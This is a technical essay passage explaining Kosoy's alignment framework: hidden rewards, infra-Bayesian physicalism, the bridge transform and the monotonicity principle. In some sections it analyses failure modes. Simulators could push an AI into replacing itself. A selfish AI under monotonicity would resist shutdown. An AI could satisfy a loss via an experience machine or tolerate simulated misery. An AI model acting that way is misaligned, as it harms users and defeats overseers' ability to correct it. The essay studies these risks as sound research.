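*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes a different approach, which it calls hidden rewards. It keeps the reward on states of a model, but makes the model deliberately incomplete. An ontology has a set of states S₀, a function ω₀ : S₀ → O that gives the observation in each state, and a transition rule. Where a POMDP has a single probability distribution, for the initial state or for the next one, an ontology has a set of permitted distributions. The reward is a function

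r : S₀ × A → ℝ

An ontology of this kind doesn't describe any particular environment. To get one, the agent adds detail. A hidden environment has its own states S, with exact probabilities for the initial state and every transition, and a translation map

λ : S → S₀

that assigns a state of the ontology to each detailed state. The detailed environment must be a refinement of the ontology, which means that after translation it obeys everything the ontology lays down. The agent's prior covers many hidden environments, each with its own λ, and r applies to all of them.

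In the greenhouse, let each state in S₀ record whether the plant is alive and which picture is on the screen. The ontology might specify that dead plants stay dead and that a watered plant survives the day with a probability between 0.8 and 1, but not how pictures depend on plants. One hidden environment might describe roots, soil and the wiring of the screen, and its λ would map "rotten roots, painted screen" to "dead, green". If the reward is 1 for a living plant and 0 for a dead one, this state gets 0, however perfect the painting. Unlike instrumental rewards, hidden rewards can therefore distinguish a living plant from an undetectable imitation.

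The drawback is that hidden rewards may be unlearnable even without traps, because nothing rules out cases like the sealed room with the lamp. Two hidden environments can produce the same observations and differ only in λ, so no evidence can distinguish them. The agenda proposes to look for the hidden rewards that correspond to something testable. The test could depend on the agent's history as well as its instrumental state, so an agent that forgot its past might lose the ability to estimate its reward. For environments without states, the field of partial monitoring already classifies how fast an agent can learn from incomplete feedback, and Kosoy hopes to extend it.

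### What a second agent would need

An AI can't necessarily take over Alice's hidden reward unchanged, even though the states "alive" and "dead" belong to neither party's interface, because her ontology refers to her interface in three places. The function ω₀ gives the pictures she sees, the transition rule gives the effects of her watering, and r can depend on her actions.

An AI with the valve and the moisture sensor would need replacements for all three. It would need a rule for how valve settings change the states in S₀. Each state would have to record a moisture reading as well as a picture, because in this framework the state determines the observation. The reward would have to ignore actions, or somebody would have to decide what each valve setting is worth in itself. Each of the AI's detailed world models would also need a map λ into the enlarged set of states.

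The ontology rules out some candidates for λ, which is an advantage over a bare list of states. Suppose a candidate λ swaps "alive" and "dead". Under this map, living plants never die and dead plants regularly come to life. In the ontology, dead plants stay dead, which rules out this map. The more laws Alice's ontology contains, the more wrong maps it rules out. An AI that knew how plants grow, reproduce and respond to drought would have little room for misinterpretation, even if it had never seen her screen.

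Ontology chains, a related but still informal construction, would treat several agents together. An ontology chain is a random process whose steps are labeled with an agent's actions and observations. In an extended version, a map assigns each physical state a collection of ontology states, one for each agent's viewpoint that the physical state contains. The greenhouse would then contain Alice's viewpoint and the AI's at the same time. However, the labels come from one interface, so Alice and the AI would have to share it, and someone would still have to indicate which viewpoint is hers.

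### Ontologies that rule nothing out

Adding laws to an ontology can rule out observations that the agent might still make. Suppose that in Alice's ontology, dead plants stay dead and pictures are always correct. A brown picture followed by a green one is then impossible. If the screen flickers and she sees this sequence, it refutes every hidden environment in her prior, and she can no longer use her theory to decide what to do. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks why the real world should agree with an ontology that only reflects what an agent happens to value, and therefore calls for undogmatic ontologies. An ontology is undogmatic if every environment the agent could observe comes from some hidden environment over it.

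The agenda lists three conditions that are hard to meet together:

- The ontology is undogmatic.
- An agent can learn to maximize r in a broad class of environments over the ontology that have no traps.
- r is a real hidden reward, so no function of the agent's actions and observations always gives the same value.

The conditions can conflict. If the states in S₀ are just the pictures on the screen and any picture may follow any other, the ontology is undogmatic and a reward for green pictures is learnable, but that reward isn't hidden. If S₀ also records whether the plant is alive, and the ontology has no laws, the reward for a living plant is hidden but unlearnable, like the lamp. Laws that connect plants to pictures can make it learnable, but they may exclude something that Alice might see.

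One ontology that meets all three conditions uses the instrumental states as S₀, with an instrumental reward and no restriction on the initial state. This shows that the conditions are consistent, but the set of states is infinite. It is also built from the agent's own actions and observations, so it has the same problems with perfect imitations and with a second agent's interface. When Kosoy first published the agenda, it was unknown whether a finite ontology could also meet the conditions. A later note in the text reports a construction that gives many examples, some of them finite.

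Even a finite undogmatic ontology would be undogmatic only for the interface used to define it. An ontology that allows every possible sequence of Alice's pictures may have no way to represent a moisture reading. Transferring her values to an AI with a different interface, and doing so again whenever the AI gets new sensors, would require states that can be described without referring to any agent's actions or observations.

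## Values defined on which computations the universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory that Kosoy and Appel propose, does not attach values to physical states. Alice and the AI share one physical world, which can be fully described without mentioning her pictures or the AI's moisture readings, so physical states look like the natural choice. But an agent in this theory starts with many hypotheses about physics, each with its own set of states, written Φ. A loss function on the states of one hypothesis gives no score to the states of the others, which is the ontological crisis again.

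One could choose a fixed set Φ₀, such as "alive" and "dead", and require every hypothesis to include a map

ν : Φ → Φ₀

Hidden rewards use a map of this kind. But ν is a bridge rule, and getting rid of bridge rules is one of the theory's main aims.

### What bridge rules cost

Predicting what a camera will record requires both the laws of physics and a rule that locates the camera in the universe and turns quantum fields into pixel values. A Cartesian agent predicts its own observations, so each of its hypotheses must contain such a rule. The rule is probably longer than the laws of physics, which is a problem for an agent that is supposed to prefer simple hypotheses.

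In Filan's 2022 AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains why this matters with the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. "All pixels are black" is a very short description for an agent that thinks in pixels, so adding a rule that a constant of nature changes whenever this happens makes a hypothesis only slightly longer. If the rule takes ten bits, a prior like AIXI's gives the new hypothesis about a thousandth of the weight of the old one, which is far too much for the idea that a towel can alter physics. In a description of the whole universe, the same rule would first have to specify the camera, at enormous length.

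In Kosoy's other example, intelligent beings in a hypothetical universe want to influence ours. They simulate the AI's observations and store them somewhere that is easy to describe in their own physics. The hypothesis that the AI lives in this simulation then needs only a short bridge rule. If that saves 100 bits, the prior favours the simulation by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The simulators can now control the AI's predictions, and might make it expect a disaster unless it replaces itself with software they designed. The AI would replace itself before it could see that the prediction was false.

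A defender of Cartesian agents can reply that an ideal learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it predicts as well as any hypothesis of a given length, so a longer rule is acceptable. Kosoy and Appel answer that a longer rule may slow practical learners much more. For example, an agent that must guess a password of n binary digits needs a number of attempts proportional to 2ⁿ, so ten extra digits multiply its learning time by about a thousand.

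The map ν has the same weaknesses. Once a hypothesis contains a rule for "the plant is dead", adding a rule that a constant of nature doubles when the plant dies takes only a few more bits. Simulators could also store a flourishing greenhouse in whatever form makes ν shortest.

### Computational universes

Kosoy and Appel locate value in computations instead. Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe y assigns an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments:

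Γ = Σᴿ

At most one member of Γ has every output right, and an agent usually doesn't know which one. Each y also assigns an output to programs that never stop, which is harmless because nothing in the physical world could ever contradict it.

In the greenhouse example, two programs each simulate a seedling for a month. Program W waters the seedling every day, and program D keeps it dry. Each outputs 1 if the seedling flowers and 0 if it doesn't. The string 10 denotes the computational universe where W outputs 1 and D outputs 0, so Γ = {00, 01, 10, 11}.

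A second ingredient describes which computations the universe runs. Let α be the subset of Γ that the physical world does not rule out. A program is realized if every member of α gives it the same output. Otherwise, nothing physical reveals its output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses 7 × 9 as an example. If α allows both 16 and 42 as the answer, then nobody has ever worked it out, typed it into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

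The true y must belong to α, since the physical world cannot rule out the truth. The loss function is therefore defined on

elΓ = {(y, α) : y ∈ α}

With two programs, each of the four computational universes belongs to eight subsets, so elΓ has 32 members. Here are six of the eight in which the truth is 10:

| Pair (y, α) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (10, {10}) | the universe runs both programs |
| (10, {10, 11}) | it runs W but not D |
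| (10, {00, 10}) | it runs D but not W |
| (10, {01, 10}) | the physical world reveals that the outputs differ, but not which is 1 |
| (10, {01, 10, 11}) | it reveals only that at least one output is 1 |
| (10, Γ) | it runs neither |

The pair (10, {00, 01}) is not allowed because its set excludes the truth, 10. The two cases of partial information show why a list of realized programs would not be enough.

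On the computationalist view, a real seedling that gets water every day carries out the same computation as W, if W simulates it accurately. A user who wants such seedlings can therefore assign a lower loss to pairs in which W is realized. The loss function's domain includes neither waterings and pictures nor valve settings and readings.

The domain also does not distinguish a process from an exact simulation of it or represent the number of copies, though people might care about both. Kosoy defends this by asking Filan when two computers running the same program stop being two copies. The computers might be in separate rooms, side by side, or combined into a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. There is no obvious place to draw a line, so Kosoy concludes that the number of copies is not a well-defined quantity. For Alice, this means that a second seedling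 adds no value if it matches the first in every detail. Real seedlings differ, so a large enough Γ would have separate computations for them, but the principle that exact copies add no value is still a substantial commitment.

### Beliefs as sets of distributions

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about computational universes and physical states. For example, an agent that runs a program on its laptop expects the number on the screen to match the program's output, even if it doesn't know that output.

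The theory represents this ignorance with infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that sees one bit a day and understands the pattern only on even days. If it wrongly assumes that the odd-day bits are coin flips, the error can stop it from learning the even-day pattern too. A set that contains every distribution for the odd days avoids this assumption. An agent that is part of the universe can't hold a complete model of it, so it always has to leave part of its model unspecified in this way.

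To evaluate a choice, the agent uses the worst member of the set Θ:

Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(z) · L(z)

The sum is over all outcomes z. For technical reasons, the weights in θ may add up to less than 1, and if Θ contains θ, it also contains every version of θ with smaller weights.

### The bridge transform

It remains to work out which computations are realized. The hypothesis Θ covers pairs (y, x), where x is a physical state. The bridge transform Br(Θ) covers triples (y, α, x). A distribution θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

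- Truth stays open: θ gives positive weight only to triples in which y ∈ α. In symbols, supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ.
- Open alternatives fit the physics: for every function s : Γ → Γ, pr χ (s × id)₊ θ ∈ Θ.

In the second condition, (s × id)₊ replaces the y in every triple with s(y) and leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ deletes the triples whose new y falls outside α, and pr drops α from the rest. Θ must allow the remaining weights on pairs (y, x). Therefore, if α leaves several outputs open, swapping one for another doesn't contradict the hypothesis about physics.

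In the interview, Kosoy explains more simply that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output.

### One program and an indicator light

Take a single program whose output is 0 or 1, so Γ = {0, 1}. The physical state is the colour of an indicator light. The agent knows nothing about the output, so its set includes every probability for it, but it does know how the light depends on it:

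| Program's output | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, here (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the program is unrealized with probability at most 1 minus this distance, here 1 - 0.3 = 0.7, and that some member of the bridge transform reaches this limit.

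0.7 is also the overlap of the two rows, 0.4 + 0.3. The light behaves as if it had two modes. With probability 0.7, it picks a colour independently of the program, choosing green four times out of seven. With probability 0.3, it displays the output, green for 0 and red for 1. The probability of green is therefore 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 if the output is 0, and 0.4 if it is 1, as in the table.

The following distribution over triples reaches the limit, for the case where the output is 0:

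| Output y | Left open, α | Light | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | green | 0.4 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | red | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0} | green | 0.3 |

If s leaves 0 unchanged, the weights add up to 0.7 for green and 0.3 for red, as the hypothesis requires. If s replaces 0 with 1, the bottom row disappears because its α does not contain 1. That leaves weights of 0.4 for green and 0.3 for red with output 1, and the hypothesis allows up to 0.4 and 0.6. Moving another 0.1 from the bottom row to the top one would break the condition by raising green's weight with output 1 to 0.5.

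An agent whose loss is 1 if the program is unrealized and 0 if realized therefore has a worst-case expected loss of 0.7. This loss would rise to 1 if the two rows of the light's table were identical, and fall to 0 if the light were always green for one output and always red for the other.

The limit is one-sided. Putting all the weight on triples with α = {0} also meets both conditions, since replacing 0 with 1 deletes everything, so the hypothesis never rules out that the program is realized. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that a more detailed description of the world could always reveal another place where the program runs, so it studies the highest probability that a computation is not realized. This one-sidedness also restricts which loss functions make sense, but a revised bridge transform removes that restriction.

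The two conditions do not follow from any prior definition of running a program, and Kosoy and Appel justify them mainly by their mathematical consequences. The quantum paper adds that allowing every function s does not yet feel fully principled. In the seedling example, this allows an s that changes W's output only when D outputs 1, although varying each program separately would seem more natural. The paper's results mainly require that, for any two computational universes, some s turns one into the other, so they might still hold under a better definition.

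The link between the light and the program may be a bridge rule under another name. Filan asks how much work it takes to specify such links. Kosoy replies that the prior covers many possible links and the agent narrows them down with evidence. I think this is an improvement, because the same two conditions apply to every program, and no hypothesis needs a separate clause about where the AI's camera is or which molecules make up a plant. But someone still has to write a program such as W and decide that it is the one that matters.

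### Combining different descriptions of physics

An agent with several hypotheses applies the bridge transform to each, drops the physical states and averages the results. If hypothesis Θᵢ has probability ζᵢ, the combined belief is

Σ ζᵢ · pr Br(Θᵢ)

where pr now keeps only the pair (y, α). One hypothesis may describe roots and another water molecules, but both end up as beliefs about elΓ, so one loss function applies to both.

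It matters whether an agent applies the transform before or after averaging over its hypotheses. Suppose that under one hypothesis a screen shows the program's output, and under another it shows the opposite digit. The screen depends on the output either way, so the program is certainly realized. But if the agent treated the digit as the whole physical state and averaged the two hypotheses equally before the transform, each digit would have probability one half whatever the output was. The averaged distribution would not depend on the output, so the program could count as unrealized.

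More detail about the same world can reveal further computations. If the indicator light belongs to a device with a memory chip that stores the output, an agent that knows about the chip concludes that the program is realized. An agent that models only the light puts the probability that the program is unrealized at up to 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that a coarser description allows everything the finer one allows, so the two conclusions are compatible. Details that depend on the program only through the light's colour, such as a random choice between two shades of green, do not change which computations are realized.

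As with instrumental rewards, the loss function therefore still applies after the AI's physical model changes, although the AI may then reach different conclusions about which computations the universe runs.

### Recovering ordinary decision problems

The agent is also a program, which takes a history as input and returns an action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares what would happen if its program responded to a red room by raising the left hand with what would happen if it responded by raising the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs the program on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room. The theory therefore does not need a separate category for observations, because they are inputs to one program among many.

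To evaluate a policy, the agent computes the worst-case loss over the pairs (y, α) in which its program acts as the policy prescribes. The program has to follow the policy only on histories that the agent has lived through, meaning that the universe also runs the program on every earlier stage of the history. Without this limit, the requirement would also cover simulations of the agent with false memories, and the agent could never trust its memory enough to learn.

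A new theory of this kind should agree with the old one where the old one works. Suppose Alice acts once, sees a picture and acts again. Her program has to respond to five situations, the start and the four combinations of action and picture, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible policies. Let Γ be the set of these policies, and let the physical states be complete records of what happens. The universe runs Alice's program on exactly the histories that occur, so the record (water, green, wait) shows only two of her responses, the one at the start and the one after watering and seeing green. The other three remain open, so α contains 2³ = 8 policies.

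Kosoy and Appel prove that each policy then has the same expected loss as in the Cartesian theory. If a brown picture has a loss of 1 and the plant is alive, a policy that starts by watering has an expected loss of 0.1 in both theories. The physicalist calculation scores each pair (y, α) by the histories on which the universe runs Alice's program.

This result needs two assumptions:

- The environment is causal, so that what Alice sees depends on what she has done and not on what she would have done in other situations.
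- Any computer that Alice can use gives outputs consistent with her policy.

Together these imply that she can't use the computer to simulate herself on any history except her actual past. The two theories can lead to different conclusions if, for example, a predictor simulates how she would respond to a brown picture she never sees. A physicalist Alice who cares only about her own experiences would count the simulated experience as hers, but a Cartesian Alice would not.

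Another theorem extends the agreement to cases that include programs unrelated to Alice, provided her beliefs about their outputs do not depend on her policy. The theorem covers most uses of a computer, but not running copies of its user.

The match with quantum mechanics is looser. The quantum paper models an agent that records its observations on a memory tape, and shows that the highest probability of a history being unrealized does not always equal the standard textbook figure. However, this highest probability is near 1 for very unlikely observations and near 0 for very likely ones.

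### When two agents have the same loss function

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* draws the conclusion that matters for the transfer. All physicalist agents define their rewards on the same domain, so saying what it means for two of them to have the same reward function is trivial. For loss functions, Alice and the AI agree if

L_Alice(y, α) = L_AI(y, α) for every (y, α) in elΓ

It now also makes sense to say that the two functions are close. Kosoy suggests to Filan that this shared domain could also help with honesty. If an AI's idea of truth concerns only its own point of view, it is unclear what an honest answer to a human would be. But the AI and the human can both refer to which programs are running and what they output.

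The claim assumes that Γ has been agreed on. When the theory recovers Alice's ordinary problem, Γ consists of her 32 policies. The corresponding set for the AI, which has six actions and ten possible readings, has 6⁶¹ members. Loss functions on these two sets can't be compared, just as the original utility functions couldn't be. Alice and the AI share a domain only if Γ includes the programs that matter to both, written in a common programming language or one that somebody can translate.

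That is much easier to supply than a common body, and the parties don't need to start with equally long lists of programs. Suppose that Alice's Γ covers only W, while the AI's covers W and D. Kosoy and Appel use a map that removes the extra program:

(y, z, α) ↦ (y, {y′ : (y′, z) ∈ α})

Here y is W's output and z is D's. The AI's pair (10, {10, 11}) becomes (1, {1}), so W is realized for Alice too. The pair (10, {00, 10}) becomes (1, {0, 1}), in which W is unrealized. The AI can therefore apply Alice's loss to its own larger domain. This is a pullback, as in the translation of histories, but here the formula determines the map, so nobody has to choose it.

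Self-regarding losses remain a problem, because the theory lets a loss depend on the agent's own source code as well as on (y, α).

### Do the two parties agree on what is running?

Alice and the AI can disagree about which pair (y, α) describes the world even if they have the same loss function. Unlike in a normal disagreement about facts, a difference in mathematical knowledge can change what counts as having happened.

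In the indicator light example, if both parties have a loss of 1 when the program is unrealized, Alice's worst-case loss is 0.7 because she does not know the program's output. The AI's loss is 0 because it is certain that the output is 0. No distribution in its hypothesis gives any weight to an output of 1, so no triple can allow that output, and the program counts as realized whatever the light does. If running the program on a reliable display adds 0.2 to the loss, Alice wants to run it and the AI sees no reason to.

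The same could happen with W. An AI that was certain how a watered seedling turns out would count W as realized even if nobody watered one. The problem is worst for a program with a one-bit output, because a rough argument may be enough to establish what that bit is. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that an agent can know something about a result without the full computation being realized. If W's output described every cell of the seedling, the AI could know in advance that the seedling would flower without knowing most of the output.

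Kosoy and Appel raise this difficulty themselves. If a hypothesis asserts a fact about computations, the bridge transform treats that fact as physically manifest, yet a hypothesis seems to be merely an agent's subjective knowledge. They reply that the agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned the fact, its own memory is physical evidence of it. Another agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist must therefore agree that the fact is manifest if the first agent learns it. Kosoy and Appel conclude only that there is possibly, in some sense, an objective fact about which computations are realized.

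The reply works if the AI calculated the program's output. When Alice finds this out, she adds the AI's memory to her description of the physical world. The memory would contain 0 if the output were 0 and 1 if it were 1, so the total variation distance rises from 0.3 to 1 and she too counts the program as realized. The reply doesn't work if a programmer built the assumption into the AI. The memory would then contain 0 whatever the program's output was, so Alice would have no reason to change her mind. Her loss would stay at 0.7 and the AI's at 0, even if the programmer's guess was right.

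Kosoy hopes for a general theorem about such cases. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem says that two agents with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Cartesian agents do not share a prior in the required sense, because each agent's prior is about its own observations. An AI could therefore conclude that it lives in a simulation while its user, who has the same evidence from a different vantage point, has no reason to think so. Kosoy conjectures in the interview that physicalist agents in the same universe would not disagree in this way, because neither gives its own viewpoint special status. Proving this would require specifying which priors Alice and the AI may start from, and the example of the built-in assumption shows that a shared domain of value does not determine those priors.

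## Carrying a user's loss function into the computational domain

A shared domain helps only if someone can define the user's loss function on it, and Alice doesn't think of her plant as a set of programs and outputs. Kosoy and Appel give recipes for rewriting several kinds of loss as a physicalized loss, which is a function of a pair (y, α), where y gives every program's output and α is the set of computational universes that the physical world doesn't rule out. Some recipes keep the user's actions, observations and source code in the formula, which makes the loss harder to transfer to an AI.

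### A loss on Alice's experiences

Suppose that Alice cares only about the pictures on her screen. She acts on three days and sees a picture after each of the first two actions, so a complete record of her life reads (action, picture, action, picture, action). Her Cartesian loss L is the number of brown pictures. Let G be the program that computes her actions. She has experienced a record, or the first part of one, if the universe runs G at every point where the record shows her acting. The physicalized loss is

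L_phys(y, α) = min over h of (max over d of L(d))

where h ranges over everything Alice has experienced, and d over the complete records that begin with h.

| What the universe runs | L_phys |
|---|---|
| Alice's program for all three days, with two green pictures | 0 |
| Her program for two days, with one green picture, and then never again | 1 |
| Two copies of her program, one with two green pictures and one with two brown | 0 |

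In the second case, her record could have continued with a green or a brown picture, and taking the maximum amounts to assuming brown. In the third, taking the minimum means using the loss of the better-off copy. If there is only one Alice and she lives for the full three days, L_phys equals L.

This loss is self-regarding because its formula contains G. Kosoy and Appel allow for such losses by making the source code an extra argument, L(G, y, α). An AI that takes over Alice's loss has to keep her code as that argument and minimize L(G_Alice, y, α). If it substitutes its own code, it will look for records of its own actions and observations, which are valve settings and moisture readings. Alice's L is not defined for these, so the original mismatch returns.

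Fixing G_Alice gives the loss the same value for everyone, but somebody has to supply a program that responds as Alice would to every possible history. Even with that program, the AI could build an experience machine that the user never has to enter. It could run the program on a computer and show it two green pictures. The universe would then contain an Alice who had experienced them, so the loss would be 0 whatever happened to the plant or to the original Alice.

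### Plants, gliders and diamonds

The next recipe covers losses that depend on things Alice doesn't see. It adds a set of states, a rule E that gives the picture for each state, and a program T. T takes the current state of the greenhouse, Alice's action and a move by "nature", which stands for anything the theory leaves open, such as the weather. It returns the next state. A record now lists states as well as pictures, and it counts only if it meets three conditions:

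- Alice has experienced the visible part.
- Every picture is the one that E gives for that state.
- The universe runs T at every step, and T's output is the next state in the record.

The loss is then a minimum over these records and a maximum over their continuations, as before. T belongs to the definition of the states, so it isn't a claim about physics that could turn out false. Painting the screen is no longer enough by itself, because a record with a living plant requires the universe to compute a living plant. (A simulated plant and a simulated Alice would still do.)

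This recipe refers to Alice's code, her pictures and her actions. Kosoy and Appel mention a variant in which T doesn't take her action as an input. In that variant, she affects the greenhouse only through the connection between her choices and the computations that the universe runs, which the agent's beliefs describe.

Their cleanest case is a loss function that doesn't refer to the agent. The agent wants gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, and a glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Let T_t be the program that computes a cell's state t steps ahead from the current states of the (2t + 1)² cells in the square centred on it.

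The recipe uses finite chunks of the grid's history that the universe computes. A chunk must include the whole past of each of its cells. For example, a cell at step 3 needs 9 cells at step 2, 25 at step 1 and 49 at step 0. The physical world must also reveal that the programs T_t give each cell the state it has in the chunk. A chunk's loss is the highest loss of any full history that contains it, and the loss of (y, α) is the lowest loss of any such chunk.

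This definition doesn't refer to actions, observations or source code. Alice and an AI with a water valve could therefore both have the glider loss in exactly the same form, as long as both have the programs T_t on their lists.

However, the definition suits "make a glider" better than "make as many gliders as possible". T_t gives the same output for a pattern wherever it lies on the grid, so once a computer has simulated one glider, a chunk can contain that glider at a thousand distant places and still meet every condition. An agent that wanted a thousand separate gliders would have no reason to simulate more than one. Giving the agent credit for copies that nobody made goes further than the principle that exact copies add no value.

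A loss function about diamonds needs a theory of physics in place of the rules of the game. One could define a diamond by its hardness and other large-scale properties, or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. The two definitions might agree in our universe and differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel treat the choice as a matter of definition. The loss then depends on whether the universe runs simulations of that theory in which diamonds occur. A real diamond counts because it carries out the same computation, if the theory is accurate. Kosoy and Appel leave open how to handle theories with random outcomes, and a plant that survives a watering with probability 0.9 would need such a theory.

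They suggest that human values aren't very different from a wish for diamonds, except that they depend on a "theory of people" implicit in the brain instead of on chemistry. On this view, Alice's loss would include a theory of plants. Somebody would have to extract that theory from her head or write it down only once, whereas they would have to supply a new map from physical states to "alive" and "dead" for every hypothesis about physics.

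### The monotonicity principle

In all these recipes, running more computations gives the minimum more records to choose from, so it can lower the loss but never raise it. Kosoy and Appel call the general requirement the monotonicity principle:

if α ⊆ α′, then L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′)

A smaller α means that the physical world reveals more about the programs' outputs. The requirement comes from the original bridge transform, which never rules out that a program is running somewhere. Since the agent prepares for the worst case, it treats any loss L as if it were

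L_max(y, α) = the largest L(y, α″) over all sets α″ that contain y and lie within α

Suppose that program J simulates a person's happy year, and program M simulates a year of misery for someone else. Leaving aside cases of partial information, Alice might have these losses:

| The universe runs | Alice's loss | Loss that the AI acts on |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 10 |
| J only | −1 | 9 |
| M only | 10 | 10 |
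| both | 9 | 9 |

In the first row, the AI has to allow that M may already be running, which would be worth 10. Its losses include the one-point benefit of J but not the ten-point cost of M. If pressing a button runs both programs, the AI presses it, even though Alice would much rather nobody did.

If a loss concerns one agent's experiences, the principle makes death the worst outcome, and extra copies of the agent never make things worse. A selfish AI would therefore have a strong reason to resist being shut down. An AI with Alice's selfish loss would treat her death as the worst outcome, and would prolong a painful illness against her wishes. If a loss concerns the wider world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and adding a disconnected world never makes things worse.

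People do seem to think that some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four possible explanations, starting with the one they find most plausible. First, perfect physicalists may have to obey the principle, but people may not be perfect physicalists. This would be unsurprising, given how long people took to stop treating minds as special. Second, the formalism may be wrong. Third, people may never be certain that death is final, so a preference for death over suffering could partly reflect a belief about what comes afterwards. Fourth, perhaps we should accept the principle, even though it looks odd.

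### Would an AI that ignores misery do much harm?

Kosoy and Appel argue that the damage might be small. If an AI learns a loss like the glider loss from its user and minimizes the physicalized version, they expect the result to be close to the user's optimum in all probable scenarios, with two exceptions. The AI could choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but if those are the only options, something has already gone badly wrong. It could also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, but it would usually have no incentive to create the bad ones. They admit that an AI seeking a compromise between several users might have such an incentive, because it could give each user a separate world, and Alice's might contain things that Bob regards as atrocities. They also say that the argument needs more careful analysis.

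In Alice's table, scarce resources discourage the AI from producing misery only when misery is useless to it. "J only" and "both" are each worth 9 to the AI, so it leaves M out if running M uses any resources. But if forced labour by simulated people let the AI run a second happy year, or the same one slightly sooner, the AI would use the labour, because its loss doesn't penalise it.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* rejects the reassurance and argues that the problem is not limited to physicalism. In its example, an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a new person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it supposes that countless tiny copies of the same torture already exist, perhaps inside quarks. If each further copy of an experience matters less than the one before, one more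 hardly matters. For instance, if the badness of n copies is √n and there are already a trillion, another adds about 0.0000005, whereas the first added 1. The ice cream keeps its full value because assuming the worst means assuming that no copies of it exist elsewhere.

The argument needs only this diminishing value of copies, which many people accept. It would fail if every copy counted equally, but physicalism relies on the assumption that exact copies add nothing. In the comments on that essay, Kosoy replies that the conclusion also requires the agent to think that anything might be running somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because it makes hypotheses behave well when an agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. Kosoy conjectures that this is important for learning, but does not know whether it is necessary.

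### A bridge transform without monotonicity

In 2025, Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented a repair, based on Kosoy's mathematics, that replaces the original operation with a conservative bridge transform. Under this transform, a program counts as running only if the hypothesis about physics contains a reason it must be.

The original transform produces a large set of distributions over what is realized. The conservative one keeps only the maximal elements, those in which the universe realizes as little as the hypothesis allows. It then adds the variants obtained by swapping outputs that α leaves open, so that the result still treats open alternatives consistently. Roughly, two rules from the old theory still hold. If one program's output determines whether another runs, the first must run too, and logically equivalent programs either both run or both don't.

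The indicator light from the previous section shows the difference. Its colour depended partly on the output of a program M, and the probability that the universe does not run M was at most 0.7. Let Alice's loss be 1 if the universe runs M and 0 otherwise.

| Link between M and the light | Worst-case loss, original transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| as above | 1 | 0.3 |
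| none | 1 | 0 |

Under the original transform, M might always be running, so an AI with Alice's loss gains nothing by disconnecting the light. Under the conservative transform, the probability that M is unrealized is exactly 0.7 rather than at most 0.7, so the AI has a reason to disconnect the light. The AI can now also act on Alice's own losses for J and M, so it doesn't press the button that runs both.

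In their original article, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the maximal elements but rejected the idea because it interferes with refinement. In the original theory, a sharper hypothesis only removes possibilities, so an agent's worst-case loss can't rise when it learns more. The conservative transform lacks this property because a sharper hypothesis can introduce possibilities that the vaguer one excluded. Suppose an AI doesn't know how the light relates to M. Nothing in its hypothesis requires M to run, so it concludes that M is unrealized and the loss is 0. Then it learns that the light is green exactly when M outputs 0. The light now reveals M's output, so M is realized and the loss is 1.

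The repair therefore moves the AI from one extreme assumption to another, from acting as if unseen misery were everywhere to acting as if there were none until it finds evidence. Kosoy thinks the old principle still reflects a limit on learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident that it isn't. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls monotonicity by far the biggest problem with the framework and the proposed solution potentially very important.

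### Finding the user and the user's values

Everything so far assumes that someone already has Alice's loss function and, for some losses, her source code. Physicalist superimitation, previously called PreDCA, is Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out both for itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it informally, as a specification of what the AI should optimize. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

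1. Find all the agents.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user it found in each hypothesis.

Finding agents requires two tools. The bridge transform gives the programs that the universe runs, and a proposed measure of agency picks out those that pursue goals. The measure looks for a utility function and a prior that make a program's policy look successful without being contrived. Its score is roughly

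−log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well) − (bits needed to describe the utility and the prior)

for the best available choice of utility and prior. Suppose that Alice's program covers five situations with two actions in each, so there are 32 possible policies. If hers is the only one that keeps the plant alive, the first term is 5 bits. If the goal and the prior take 2 bits to describe, her score is 3. One could also credit her with the goal of doing exactly what she does. That goal fits perfectly too, but describing it takes the same 5 bits as describing her policy, so the score is 0. Kosoy uses this feature to answer an argument by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function, because some utility function fits any behaviour.

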